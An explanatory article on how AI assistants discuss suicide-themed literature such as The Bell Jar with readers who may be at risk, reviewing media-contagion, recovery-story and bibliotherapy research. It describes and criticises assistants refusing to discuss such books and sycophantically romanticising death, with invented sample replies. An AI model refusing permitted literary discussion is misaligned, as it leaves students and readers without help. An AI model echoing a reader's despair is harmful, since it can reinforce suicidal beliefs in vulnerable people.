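# How an AI assistant should discuss dark literature with readers who may be at risk

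## Why is talking about dark books a hard case for an AI assistant?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about books. Sylvia Plath's novel *The Bell Jar* (1963), often assigned in school and university courses, follows Esther Greenwood, a gifted student who falls into a severe depression, tries to end her life and partly recovers in hospital. Suppose three people each ask an assistant, "Why does Esther in *The Bell Jar* feel that way?"

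One of them is a student with an essay due in the morning. The best reply is ordinary literary criticism. The sources of Esther's trouble in the novel include the narrow futures that 1950s America offers a clever young woman, her father's death when she was a child, and an illness that prizes and a glamorous job do nothing to relieve. Esther also tells the story herself, looking back, so the reader sees the illness as she experienced it. The student needs the assistant to discuss the suicide attempt plainly, because an essay that avoided it would be bad.

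Another sender is an adult who has been depressed and rereads the novel because Plath describes something that friends never quite understood. This reader probably wants to talk about how accurate the description is, or how funny the book is, which surprises most people who know it only by reputation. A list of themes wouldn't offer that conversation, and a helpline number in the first line of the reply would feel like a rejection.

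The last sender has been thinking about suicide for weeks and has told no one. This person's question about Esther may also be about themselves. It still deserves an answer, but a good answer would include less literary criticism and would carefully distinguish Esther's view of her situation from the facts. She is certain that nothing will change, and then her situation does change, though she isn't sure the change will last. The answer would also give the reader a chance to say how they are, perhaps by asking. If the reader then talks about suicide, the assistant should set the book aside for the time being and help involve another person.

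A teacher who got this question in class would see the student's face and know something about their year, but an assistant has only the question and sometimes earlier messages. Those messages can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something quite different after signs of distress. When the question about Esther is the first message, the assistant has no such context and must write an answer that suits any of the three.

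### The books and the readers

Dark literature here means fiction, poetry, memoir or philosophy in which despair, self-harm or the wish to die is a main subject. *The Bell Jar* is a clear example, as is Albert Camus's essay *The Myth of Sisyphus*, which begins with the question of whether life is worth living. A detective story with many murders does not qualify, and *Romeo and Juliet* is a borderline case.

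An at-risk reader is someone who has suicidal thoughts, self-harms or has a related illness such as depression, whether or not they have said so. An assistant will often be talking to at-risk readers without knowing it. The adult who finds Plath consoling may be one of them if the depression has not gone away, since a reader can be consoled by a book and still be in danger.

Suicidal thinking itself covers a wide range. The clinical term is suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life, from a passing wish to be dead to a definite plan. Kentopp, Francisco and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Next‐Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At‐Risk Youth*, separate passive ideation, a wish to be dead without any explicit thought of killing oneself, from active ideation, which is any thought of ending one's own life. Clinicians often grade the range more finely with a questionnaire called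 the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. CHOP's *Suicide Risk Assessment and Care Planning*, a guide for clinicians at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, gives its five levels, which run from least to most severe:

1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up;
2. general thoughts of ending one's life, with no thought of how;
3. thoughts that include a possible method, without any intention of acting;
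4. some intention of acting, without a specific plan;
5. a plan, wholly or partly worked out, and some intention of carrying it out.

Much of what people write about dark literature sounds like the first level. "I understand why she just wanted to sleep" could be about Esther, the person writing it, or both.

The mild end of the scale also matters, because passive ideation is associated with a higher risk of later suicide attempts. Kentopp and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which nearly 11% of people in general-population samples, and as many as half in psychiatric samples, had experienced it at some point in their lives. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, treat self-injury without any wish to die as a distinct behaviour, although it often occurs alongside suicidal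 thoughts and raises the risk of them. They also point out that someone can move toward crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation. An assistant that sorted its reader into "safe" or "at risk" at the first message and then stopped paying attention could miss these changes.

A reader in distress can call or text 988 in the United States or Canada, or find a service elsewhere through the online directory Find A Helpline. If the danger is immediate, they can call the local emergency number.

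### Refusing and romanticising

An assistant can fail the senders of the question about Esther by refusing to talk about the book. An invented example:

> "I'm sorry, but I can't discuss material that involves suicide. If you are struggling, please contact a crisis line."

If the assistant refuses to discuss a dark book, the student gets no help, and the adult who treasures the book sees it treated as a hazard. Refusing may be worse for the suicidal reader. Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specialises in suicide, argues in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) that treating the subject as forbidden encourages secrecy and stigma and can leave a person feeling rejected, without making anyone less suicidal. Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that cutting off a conversation with someone in crisis may itself be a harm.

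The crisis line in the invented reply is good information, but it would be only one line of the safety plan that clinicians help suicidal patients write. This short document also lists the person's own warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, along with steps to put dangerous means out of reach. Outright refusal is a separate problem and may be rare. In its own tests on the subject, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that its late-2025 models refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests.

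The opposite failure is romanticising, which means presenting death or suicide as beautiful, peaceful, noble or a solution, in the speaker's own voice. Again an invented reply:

> "Esther sees more clearly than anyone around her. Her longing for death is the most beautiful thing in the novel."

The invented reply goes wrong mostly by leaving Esther out and presenting her view as a judgment on the world. A critic who writes that Esther imagines death as a relief is describing a character, and the novel supports that description. The reply is also poor criticism, since much of the novel's irony is directed at Esther's certainties. A student who copied it into an essay might lose a mark, but someone who already suspects that only the despairing see clearly would take it as agreement.

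Language models tend to agree with what their users say and amplify it, even if no one designs them to. This tendency is called sycophancy. When a reader loves a bleak book, an assistant can easily admire it too, a little more warmly with each reply. Freedenthal wants chatbots to talk about suicide, but is equally firm that they must not glamorise it or confirm anyone's belief that life isn't worth living. Cole (2026), in *Tell Everyone*, reports on one lawsuit against OpenAI over the suicide of Austin Gordon, who had allegedly become emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

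Dark books are a hard case in large part because avoiding one of the two failures can make the other more likely. The crudest way to stop an assistant from romanticising death is to stop it from talking about death at all. But if developers teach it to go along with any literary request because "it's only a book", it has little to restrain it when the conversation is no longer about the book.

### How many people this concerns

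OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

These are small fractions of a very large number of users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, reported more than 900 million users a week but no new suicide rate. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied that count by the earlier rate to get more than 1.35 million people a week. That is a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude, but the rate and the user count come from different dates, and the estimate covers only one company's product.

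The rate is uncertain, and OpenAI warned that its figures could change materially as its methods improve. Rare messages are hard to count automatically. If 500 in a million messages show suicidal thoughts, in line with OpenAI's estimate, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand would flag about 1,000 harmless messages, twice the number of real cases. A message that quotes a despairing poem could plausibly be among them.

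The weekly count probably also leaves out many at-risk readers. It covers people who give explicit signs of planning or intent, roughly the upper end of the Columbia scale. Surveys that ask people directly find many more who have serious thoughts of suicide but no plan. According to SAMHSA (2026), the US government's agency for mental health and substance use, 5.3% of American adults, about 13.9 million people, had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025. That is about three times the 1.8% who made a plan, and 0.9% attempted suicide. A yearly survey of one country isn't directly comparable to a weekly count of a global product's users, but it suggests that many people could ask about Esther Greenwood while having suicidal thoughts and give no explicit sign of them.

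How many of these conversations involve a book at all is unknown. OpenAI did not break its estimate down by topic.

### What shapes a reply

Several systems shape what the reader sees. The main one is a language model, which learns from a huge amount of text and then gets further training that rewards some kinds of answer over others. Anthropic bases those rewards partly on people's judgments of how Claude should behave and partly on material drawn from its own view of Claude's character. Developers also write down rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's public framework for how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation on its website begins. A classifier, a smaller AI model that runs alongside the main one, scans the conversation for signs of suicide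 or self-harm. On Anthropic's site, a positive result brings up a banner with links to crisis services. OpenAI goes further in one respect and can switch a sensitive conversation to a different, safer model partway through.

Under its written protocol, Anthropic shows the banner not only to people in personal distress but also to people discussing fiction or other media centred on suicide or self-harm. All three people asking about *The Bell Jar* might therefore see the same banner, whatever Claude wrote to them. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from a separate detection system, and that a reader who dismisses it won't see it again for about two hours. The company would rather offer help to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. For the student, the banner is a small interruption, and it means Claude's reply can answer the question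 about Esther without repeating the phone numbers.

Other companies handle these conversations differently. Saltz and Leibowicz compared public policies in February 2026 and found that Google's Gemini would redirect prompts it rated as probable self-harm to crisis resources and end the conversation there. ChatGPT was more likely to continue and offer calming exercises. Meta supplied a filter for its Llama models and let outside developers decide whether to turn it on. The same question about the same novel could therefore get quite different responses in different apps, and testing one layer of an app, such as the model or a filter, may reveal little about the others. Anthropic, for example, runs its suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt, so its scores reflect the underlying model more than the finished product.

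### The gap in the research

There is little direct research on what happens when people discuss literature with a chatbot, and even less on what happens when those people are at risk. Anthropic has run related tests that include ambiguous requests, with fiction among the examples, but it published scores only for the clearly dangerous and clearly harmless requests.

Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from neighbouring fields, and none of it fits exactly. Researchers on suicide and the media have mostly studied the effects of news stories and television series, which may reach a whole country but involve no conversation. Studies of reading as a support for mental health often involve a therapist or group leader. Teachers have long experience with these books, but they know their students. Tests of chatbots study the right technology, but many use messages in which the danger is far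 more obvious than in a question about Esther.

A direct study would also need an agreed standard for a good reply, which is hard to establish. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate its models' answers in serious mental health conversations, the raters agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

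## Do stories about suicide harm readers or protect them?

Researchers studying suicide and the media have looked for two opposite effects. The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after the media report or portray one. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal thoughts or suicides after stories about people who came through a suicidal crisis. The names come from a novel and an opera, but little of the evidence is about novels or operas.

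If novels set off suicides the way some news stories seem to, developers would have a reason to keep assistants from discussing certain books. An assistant might also do some good by pointing out any survival in a dark book, if stories of survival protect people.

### Goethe's *Werther*

Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* came out in 1774. Its hero falls in love with a woman engaged to another man and eventually takes his own life. The book became a bestseller in Germany and then across Europe. Readers dressed like Werther, in a blue tailcoat and yellow waistcoat, and soon there were claims that some had also copied his death. Some cities banned the book. Goethe wrote in 1814 that his friends, and later members of the public, had wrongly thought they ought to act out the story.

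Nobody can check whether suicides rose after Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* appeared in 1774, because reliable figures for the period don't exist. Historians rely on letters, diaries and newspapers. A search of digitised German, Austrian and Swiss newspapers, published in 2023, returned 7,473 articles. Only 12 of them linked a particular death to the novel, and they yielded eight cases that earlier writers had missed. Those eight run from 1780 to 1903, which doesn't look much like an outbreak. Usually, someone had found a copy of the book near the body, or the person had mentioned it in writing. That suggests the book mattered to them, but they might have died by suicide even if they hadn't read it.

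The newspapers wrote far more about the supposed epidemic than about actual cases. In 1915 an Austrian paper repeated the saying that *Werther* had caused more suicides than it has letters. But a writer in Leipzig had noted in 1783 that everyone had expected a wave of deaths and that it had not come. Some papers may have deliberately withheld cases. One announced in 1777 that it knew of worse events but would not print them, to spare the families. The novel probably played a part in a few deaths, but there is no proof of an epidemic.

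### News reports

The sociologist David Phillips named the Werther effect in 1974, though he conceded that nobody had conclusively shown widespread imitation of Werther. He studied suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times* since the Second World War and found that the national number of suicides rose after them. This finding led to a large field of research. *When severe violence becomes a script* (2026), a paper on media imitation across several kinds of violence, still treats suicide as the best-established case.

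By 2020 there were more than 150 studies, of uneven quality. In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues kept 31 of them and based their main results on the 20 with less serious weaknesses. After news reports of a celebrity's suicide, the number of suicides was about 13% higher than expected without the reports, typically over four weeks. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) was 8% to 18%.

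For coverage of suicide in general, each additional article was associated with a ratio of 1.002, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. This figure came from only five studies, which usually tracked deaths for about a day. An effect too small to detect for one article could also add up over hundreds. Even so, the contrast with celebrity deaths suggests that a report's content matters more than the fact that it mentions suicide.

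Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues propose several ways a report of a suicide might do harm. Readers may identify with the person who died, or come to see suicide as a normal response to trouble. A vulnerable person may also learn about a method from the report. Their results fit at least two of these ideas. Suicides rose by 17% after the deaths of entertainers and by 8% after those of other celebrities, who presumably inspire less attachment. Suicides by the same method as the celebrity's rose by 30% when the media had reported that method.

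Some of this could apply to conversations about books. Plath died by suicide in 1963, a few weeks after *The Bell Jar* came out, and a conversation about Esther can easily become one about Plath. The subject is then the death of a real and much admired person, which is closer to celebrity news than to fiction. But the news studies followed the public for no more than two months after a report, so they can't show whether a death from 1963 still has any such effect.

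The 13% figure may be somewhat too high. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and the published results were lopsided in a way that suggests some were missing. Three of the 14 studies of celebrity deaths also concerned the same actor, Robin Williams, and leaving out two of them lowered the estimate to 10%. Neither problem removes the effect, and the evidence from news coverage is still by far the strongest support for the Werther effect. However, that evidence is about real deaths, and the analysis excluded fiction.

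### Fiction on screen

The closest equivalent for fiction is a later analysis by an overlapping team, *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021). The team searched for studies that compared suicides or suicide attempts before and after a fictional portrayal. Their search terms covered books, plays and songs as well as television, but all twelve studies that qualified concern television series, television films or streaming. The oldest portrayal is a 1972 BBC series about a suicide prevention service, and the others include American soap operas and episodes of *EastEnders* and *Casualty*.

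Most of the twelve studies had serious flaws, such as not accounting for long-term trends in suicide. Only four met the team's standard for the main analysis, and three of those concern a single series, *13 Reasons Why*, which Netflix released in March 2017. It is about the suicide of Hannah Baker, a 17-year-old who blames her classmates. Mental health organisations objected that the series showed her death explicitly and made seeking help look useless. They also feared viewers would conclude that a suicide might do other people good. Netflix later removed the scene of her death.

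The main analysis included two studies of suicides, both about *13 Reasons Why*, using figures from the United States and Canada. Their pooled rate ratio was 1.18, with an interval of 1.09 to 1.27. If 100 young people would otherwise have died by suicide in the months after the release, this ratio would correspond to 118 deaths, and the interval to between 109 and 127. The table shows all the pooled results on the same scale.

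| What the studies counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Number where 100 were expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides after news of a celebrity's suicide | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 113 (108 to 118) |
| Suicides after screen fiction, sounder studies only | 2 | 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27) | 118 (109 to 127) |
| Suicides after screen fiction, weaker studies added | 6 | 1.18 (1.00 to 1.40) | 118 (100 to 140) |
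| Attempts after screen fiction, sounder studies only | 2 | 1.33 (0.84 to 2.09) | 133 (84 to 209) |
| Attempts after screen fiction, weaker studies added | 6 | 1.25 (1.07 to 1.47) | 125 (107 to 147) |

The result for attempts looks larger but is much less certain. For every 100 attempts expected, the sounder studies are compatible with anything from 16 fewer to 109 more. Adding the weaker studies narrows that range, but the team distrusted their data.

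There are other reasons for caution about the fiction results. The spread of published results suggests that publication bias was likely in the studies of suicide and possible in the studies of attempts. Two members of the team had also led the two *13 Reasons Why* studies behind the 1.18, and one of them helped rate the quality of all the studies. They disclosed this, but a separate group might have made different choices.

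Ferguson's earlier meta-analysis, published in 2019, reached the opposite conclusion, that fictional portrayals do not lead to imitation. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that Ferguson combined laboratory experiments with population statistics, and suicides with symptoms of depression. They also say he left out several key studies and did not formally assess the quality of the rest. These criticisms are substantial, since an average over such different things is hard to interpret, but they don't make the case for imitation strong. With so few sound studies, the answer for fiction depends heavily on what happened in the spring of 2017.

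### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

In 2019 a team led by Jeffrey Bridge found that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 rose in April 2017, the first full month after the release, and ran above the forecast for the rest of the year. The increase appeared only in boys. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, removed the long-term trend from the same monthly figures in a different way. Romer still found the April rise in boys, but also found an equally large rise in March, before almost anyone could have watched the series, and no overall increase across the three months after the release.

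Romer also thought it odd that a story about a girl's death would affect only boys. Suicide among American boys and young men aged 15 to 19 was rising quickly at the time, by 20% between 2016 and 2017 alone, and a single television series was unlikely to explain that. For girls, Romer found a small rise in April that could have been chance.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that their models had allowed for trends and seasons, and that Romer had reproduced their main finding. To explain March, they pointed out that Netflix was already running trailers aimed at young people. As for the boys, they noted that a male character in the series also attempts suicide, so a boy watching had someone to identify with.

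The explanation for March is the weakest part of this reply, because trailers would need to have had about as much effect as the series itself. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”*, pointed out that discussion on Twitter picked up only in April, and that Google searches about suicide did not noticeably rise before April 6. Conversations with a crisis line did not change in March and fell sharply soon after the release. Romer also argued that the forecasting method Bridge's team used assumes a straight-line trend, so an accelerating rise would look like an effect of the series.

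The pooled figure of 1.18 uses an American analysis led by Niederkrotenthaler, which included people up to the age of 19, instead of Bridge's study. Bridge and colleagues cite that analysis as independent support because it found an association in both sexes. Romer replies that it has the same timing problem, since suicides among young men were already up in March. The 2021 meta-analysis treated the month before the release separately, which keeps March from distorting the comparison but doesn't explain why suicides were high that month.

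*Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (2023), a systematic review of 27 articles about the series, reports a separate Canadian result of 40 more deaths than expected. It also describes later work in which the American effect disappeared after Romer removed seasonal patterns. Some researchers found that viewers became more willing to discuss mental health or seek help, while others found more suicidal thoughts and self-harm among vulnerable viewers. The reviewers did not think the evidence could establish cause and effect.

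Deaths did rise, and the series may have contributed. Even Romer thinks the first season probably did young, vulnerable female viewers more harm than good. But the estimate changes so much with the treatment of a single month that it is a poor basis for any precise claim about fiction.

### Books

Direct evidence on books is scarce. Netflix adapted *13 Reasons Why* from a 2007 novel by Jay Asher, but none of the twelve studies looked at the novel's effect. In *Copycat Effects of Fictional Suicide* (2009), Stack reviewed research on films, novels and plays together and found no overall increase in suicides after fictional portrayals, although people who did die tended to use the method the story had depicted. If that tendency is real, a novel's details of the method could be a hazard even if its theme is not, and an assistant can discuss the theme without repeating those details.

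Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *The werther effect revisited*, used Google's collection of scanned books to measure how much American books dealt with suicide from 1950 to 2000, and compared this with the national suicide rate. They used a Granger causality test, which checks whether adding the past values of one series improves a forecast based on another series' own past. Coverage of suicide in nonfiction books helped to predict the suicide rate, even after they accounted for the *New York Times* and films, but coverage in fiction did not.

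This is mildly reassuring about novels, but the test measures what publishers printed without accounting for who read it. A novel that harmed or helped a few dozen readers would not visibly change a country's suicide rate. Prediction also doesn't prove causation. Writers may produce more nonfiction about suicide when they sense that a problem is growing, in which case the books would precede the deaths without causing them.

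Reading a novel may be less dangerous than watching a death on screen, though this is only a guess. The reader has to imagine the scene and usually spends days or weeks with the character, while a viewer can finish a whole series in a weekend. Developers have no good reason, based on the evidence, to treat dark novels as a danger to the general public, but we don't know how such a novel affects an at-risk reader.

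### From a population to one reader

Even a well-established rate ratio would be of little use in judging the risk to the person asking the question. In a hypothetical country with a million teenagers, 100 would be expected to die by suicide over a certain period. If a series with a rate ratio of 1.18 came out, 118 would die. Those 18 extra deaths would be a public health disaster, but the chance of dying for a teenager picked at random would have gone from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.2 in 10,000.

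The average also hides differences between people. The 18 extra deaths could mean that the series led to 18 suicides and prevented none, or that it led to 30 and prevented 12, and population statistics would look the same either way. The researchers do not know whether the people who died had seen the series. The risk is also very unlikely to be spread evenly: most viewers are probably not affected, but the effect on someone already thinking about suicide could be much greater than the average.

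Romer and several colleagues surveyed the same group of Americans twice and found that reactions to the second season of *13 Reasons Why* differed widely. Among the more vulnerable, those who watched the whole season were less suicidal afterwards than people who hadn't watched. Those who started and then stopped did worse, especially if they had been at risk to begin with. The series may have upset those who stopped, or people who were already getting worse may have been more likely to turn it off. Either way, it would be sensible for an assistant to take notice when a reader says they had to put a book down.

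Unlike a broadcaster, an assistant is usually discussing a story that the person already knows or has to read. Someone who asks about Esther Greenwood has usually read The Bell Jar or been assigned it for a course, so declining to discuss it does not undo the exposure, and the assistant controls only what it adds. Details of method and the idea that help is useless both appeared in the portrayals that researchers suspect of doing harm. Safe-messaging guidelines, which are health bodies' advice on how to talk about suicide, warn against both. An assistant rarely needs details of method to discuss literature, and it can present the idea that help is useless as a character's belief.

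### The Papageno effect

In 2010, an observational study linked news items about people who had survived a suicidal crisis to a small fall in suicides. Researchers named the finding after Papageno, the bird-catcher in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*. He believes he has lost the woman he loves and prepares to end his life, until three boys remind him that he has something else to try.

*Is the narrative the message?* (2022) extended this kind of work to reports with different storylines. Suicides declined over time after reports with a protective story, increased after reports with a harmful one, and changed little after reports with neither. The paper also discusses a song by the rapper Logic whose title is a crisis line's telephone number. Calls to the line rose considerably, and there were fewer suicides when people were talking about the song most on social media. Like the research on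 *13 Reasons Why*, these are population studies, so something else may have changed at the same time.

Randomised trials avoid that problem because researchers choose at random who sees the story. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, obtained the original data from eight trials with 2,350 participants. Some participants read a newspaper article of about two pages in which a person describes getting through a suicidal crisis. Others watched a video or documentary or explored a prevention website. The comparison groups got similar material on another subject, such as a local building project, vaccination or the benefits of joining the Boy Scouts.

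The main analysis covered 569 people in six of the trials, all considered vulnerable to suicide in some way. Those who saw a story of recovery scored 0.22 standard deviations lower for suicidal thoughts than the comparison group, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.39. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. On a questionnaire where it was 10 points, the difference would be about 2 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw a recovery story would score lower than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

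Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that this effect is small, but argue that it could still be worthwhile because a newspaper article costs little and can reach many people. They also stress that the stories did not appear to harm vulnerable people. Harm was a real possibility, since well-meant messages about suicide have sometimes backfired.

The result is fragile in some respects. When the researchers included everyone in the six trials, vulnerable or not, the difference shrank to 0.06 and was compatible with no effect. They had planned to report results by level of vulnerability, and decided to make the vulnerable group their main analysis only after registering the study. They disclosed this change and explained, reasonably, that these are the people prevention is meant to help. But the vulnerable group was broadly defined. In three of the six trials, it meant people who scored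 in the upper half of participants for suicidal thoughts, which would include many in no immediate danger.

The evidence on suicidal thoughts is also indirect. Most of the trials measured reasons for living or confidence in one's ability to cope rather than how often people thought about suicide, and one used a reaction-time test. The only trial in the main analysis with a standard questionnaire on suicidal thoughts tested a three-hour documentary for men, and found practically no difference between the groups four weeks later. That could mean the effect is mostly on hope and confidence, or that it had faded by then. No trial was designed to show whether fewer people attempted suicide. All of the trials took place in Austria or Australia, and members of the review team carried out every one.

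Recovery stories had no clear effect on help-seeking. Across four trials, vulnerable people who saw one were slightly more inclined to look for help, by 0.14 standard deviations, but the interval ran from a decrease of 0.15 to an increase of 0.43. The exception was the same documentary for men, which dealt directly with the idea that a man shouldn't need help and raised men's intentions to seek it. A good ending alone may not be enough to change what people do next. *Development and Evaluation of a German Suicide Prevention Website for Men* (2026), which describes a site built around short films of three men talking about their own crises, still calls the findings on help-seeking inconclusive.

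Newer work has also begun to study people at more definite risk. In *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults*, Harness, Gardner and colleagues (2025) filmed young adults describing how they had overcome suicidal crises, then showed the interviews to others of a similar age who had thought about suicide in the past month. These viewers are much more like the suicidal reader who asks about Esther. But the pilot study tested whether viewers found the films acceptable and suitable, and it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the films reduced suicidal thoughts.

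None of this research tested dark literature as most people would understand it. The 2022 analysis included only personal accounts that had a clear message of hope and recovery and left out fatal and near-fatal suicidal acts. *The Myth of Sisyphus* would not qualify because it is an argument rather than an account of anyone's recovery. *The Bell Jar* comes nearer, but Esther's suicide attempt and uncertain recovery would still exclude it. It is unknown whether reminding a reader that Esther gets better would reduce suicidal thoughts, as the newspaper articles seem to have done a little.

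## What does reading do for people who are already unwell?

An adult who rereads *The Bell Jar* because Plath described depression accurately is using a novel to feel better, or at least less alone. Reading to improve one's mental health is called bibliotherapy. A doctor may recommend the book, a group may read it together, or the reader may choose it independently. A conversation with an assistant about a dark book can become informal bibliotherapy, even if neither the reader nor the developer intended it.

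### Manuals and novels

Most of the good evidence for bibliotherapy concerns self-help manuals, which are quite unlike Plath's books. Self-help bibliotherapy uses these manuals, usually based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), to teach people to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do from day to day. Creative bibliotherapy uses fiction, poetry or other literary works.

Many trials have tested self-help manuals. *Recent developments in bibliotherapy for adolescent depression* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the manuals' benefits as well established across age groups, and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends CBT-based self-help books for mild to moderate depression. One meta-analysis of bibliotherapy for depressed or anxious children and adolescents found an average improvement of 0.52 standard deviations, with an interval of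 0.15 to 0.89. But the benefits for teenagers may not last. In a review of eight long-term trials, adults' symptoms improved in every trial that included them, while four trials with adolescents found no significant effect.

It is hard to draw conclusions about novels from research on self-help manuals. A manual contains advice and exercises, while a novel about depression may have no character who gives good advice. In *Literary reading and eating disorders* (2018), Emily Troscianko also points out that researchers tend to treat self-help books as a cheap substitute for a therapist and ignore how they are written. The manual used most often in eating disorder research includes short, presumably invented stories told from a patient's point of view, and nobody has checked whether those stories contribute anything. Liao and colleagues call the evidence for creative bibliotherapy relatively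 limited.

### The similarity thesis

Bibliotherapy grew out of a library tradition in which, according to *Regression in the service of bibliotherapy*, librarians recommended books to suit people's difficulties. The classical account of how fiction heals also relies on a match between the book and the reader's problem. The reader identifies with a character, gains insight into their own illness through that character, and then finds in the story a way of dealing with the problem. Some versions add catharsis, a release of emotion. On this account, a depressed student would recognise herself in Esther, realise that her own certainty that nothing will change is part of the illness, and perhaps ask for help.

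If identification starts the process, a text should help more the closer its character's situation is to the reader's. This claim is called the similarity thesis. Traditional advice is also to choose a realistic story with a happy ending that resolves the problem. By those standards, *The Bell Jar* would be a good match for many depressed young women, but its ending would be too uncertain.

Troscianko objects that the evidence for the classical account consists largely of very small patient surveys and case reports written by students. Its supporters also have not said which similarities count, so it is unclear whether a reader needs a character of the same age, sex or education, or only one with the same illness. Troscianko also argues that if similarity were what helped, people could just reread their own diaries, so anything more that a novel offers must come from the differences between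 the character's life and the reader's.

She also doubts that every patient lacks insight. People with long-standing eating disorders often understand their illness very well but still can't act on what they know. A story about a completely different life might help them more, by making it believable that their own could change.

The similarity thesis is still influential. Liao and colleagues suggest that bibliotherapy may work mainly through texts that fit the reader's psychological state, but they warn that some stories can trigger distress.

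### What readers with eating disorders reported

The best test of the similarity thesis so far comes from research on eating disorders. Troscianko ran an online survey with Beat, a British eating disorder charity. Of the 885 respondents, 773 said they had experience of an eating disorder. Almost all the respondents were women, and their average age was 28. Among those with an eating disorder, 69% had looked for a book to help them with it, and 36% had found a book helpful.

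The main analysis had a 2 × 2 design, which means that it crossed two kinds of fiction with two kinds of reader. The fiction was either about eating disorders or of whatever other type the respondent usually read. The readers either had a history of an eating disorder or did not. This arrangement can show whether the type of fiction matters, whether the reader's history matters, and whether the history changes the effect of the fiction. Respondents rated the effects of their reading from −3 (a major negative effect) to +3 (a major positive one). These were the average ratings:

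| Effect on | Fiction about eating disorders | Preferred other fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | −1.31 | +1.15 |
| Self-esteem | −1.26 | +0.25 |
| Feelings about one's body | −1.48 | −0.03 |
| Diet and exercise habits | −1.04 | +0.22 |

The difference between the two types of fiction was statistically significant in every row and the reverse of what the similarity thesis predicts. Of the 365 respondents who had read fiction about eating disorders, 243 said it had made their diet and exercise habits worse, and 59 of those called the change major. Readers with a history of an eating disorder reported more harm to their habits and their feelings about their bodies than other readers did. For mood and self-esteem, the reader's history made no significant difference, but only about 30 people without an eating disorder had read such fiction, so the comparison is weak.

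The written answers suggest that this is because readers often took from a book whatever supported the illness and overlooked the rest. One woman in her early twenties said she didn't blame the authors, because the disorder itself "screens out that information about pain and suffering". Another respondent said that reading *The Hobbit* just makes one want food. If an illness can affect how someone reads even that book, an author's good intentions offer little protection.

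Eighteen respondents also described seeking out books about eating disorders in order to make themselves more ill, which Troscianko calls self-triggering. The survey had no question about this, so 18 is probably an undercount, and we can't tell from it how common the behaviour is. One woman in her thirties had used such books this way when she was younger. By the time of the survey she wanted to recover, and the books just made her sad instead of triggering her.

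Memoirs about eating disorders received the highest harmfulness score of any type of book, 73%, but they also scored 77% for helpfulness. Respondents valued learning what recovery might involve, seeing their illness from another person's perspective, or knowing that they weren't alone. One reader recovering from anorexia noticed that she envied characters who were still ill and concluded that she was not yet entirely better, which was uncomfortable but possibly useful to learn.

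The survey has serious limits, most of which Troscianko sets out herself. Respondents were recalling effects, sometimes from years earlier, and she had no measurements from the time. They may have reported what they believed such books do. People who were more ill may have been more likely to read about eating disorders in the first place. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may care about reading more than most patients do. Troscianko settled on her two hypotheses only after looking at the rest of the survey data. The comparison was also slightly unfair, since one side was each respondent's favourite kind of fiction, which people presumably read because they enjoy it.

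### Testing a memoir before publication

An experiment can avoid some of these problems. Troscianko had written *The Hungry Anorexic*, a memoir of her own anorexia and recovery, but her survey results gave her reason to worry about publishing it. Troscianko, Riestra-Camacho and Carney therefore tested it on readers first, in *Ethics-testing an eating disorder recovery memoir* (2024).

About half of the memoir deals with recovery, which similar books often cover in only a few pages at the end. Much of the book is a dialogue between voices that turn out to belong to one person. The anorexic reasoning appears in full, but another voice always answers it.

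The researchers randomly assigned women with a current eating disorder to read either the memoir or *Ten Zen Questions*, Susan Blackmore's book about consciousness and meditation. Sixty-four women finished in time for the analysis. They completed a standard questionnaire on eating disorder severity a week before they began reading and again about two weeks after they finished. A second questionnaire measured how ready they were to change.

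Before the trial, the team told the university's ethics board what result would stop publication. Severity would have to worsen, and worsen more in the memoir group, with a difference between the groups of more than 0.8 standard deviations. A difference of that size would leave the average memoir reader worse off than about 79% of those who read the other book. The team also planned to edit the memoir if readers' comments revealed serious problems.

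Both groups improved, with a medium to large reduction in severity and a very large increase in readiness to change. Which book the women had read made no significant difference to either result. The rule therefore allowed Troscianko to publish the book, which she did later in 2024.

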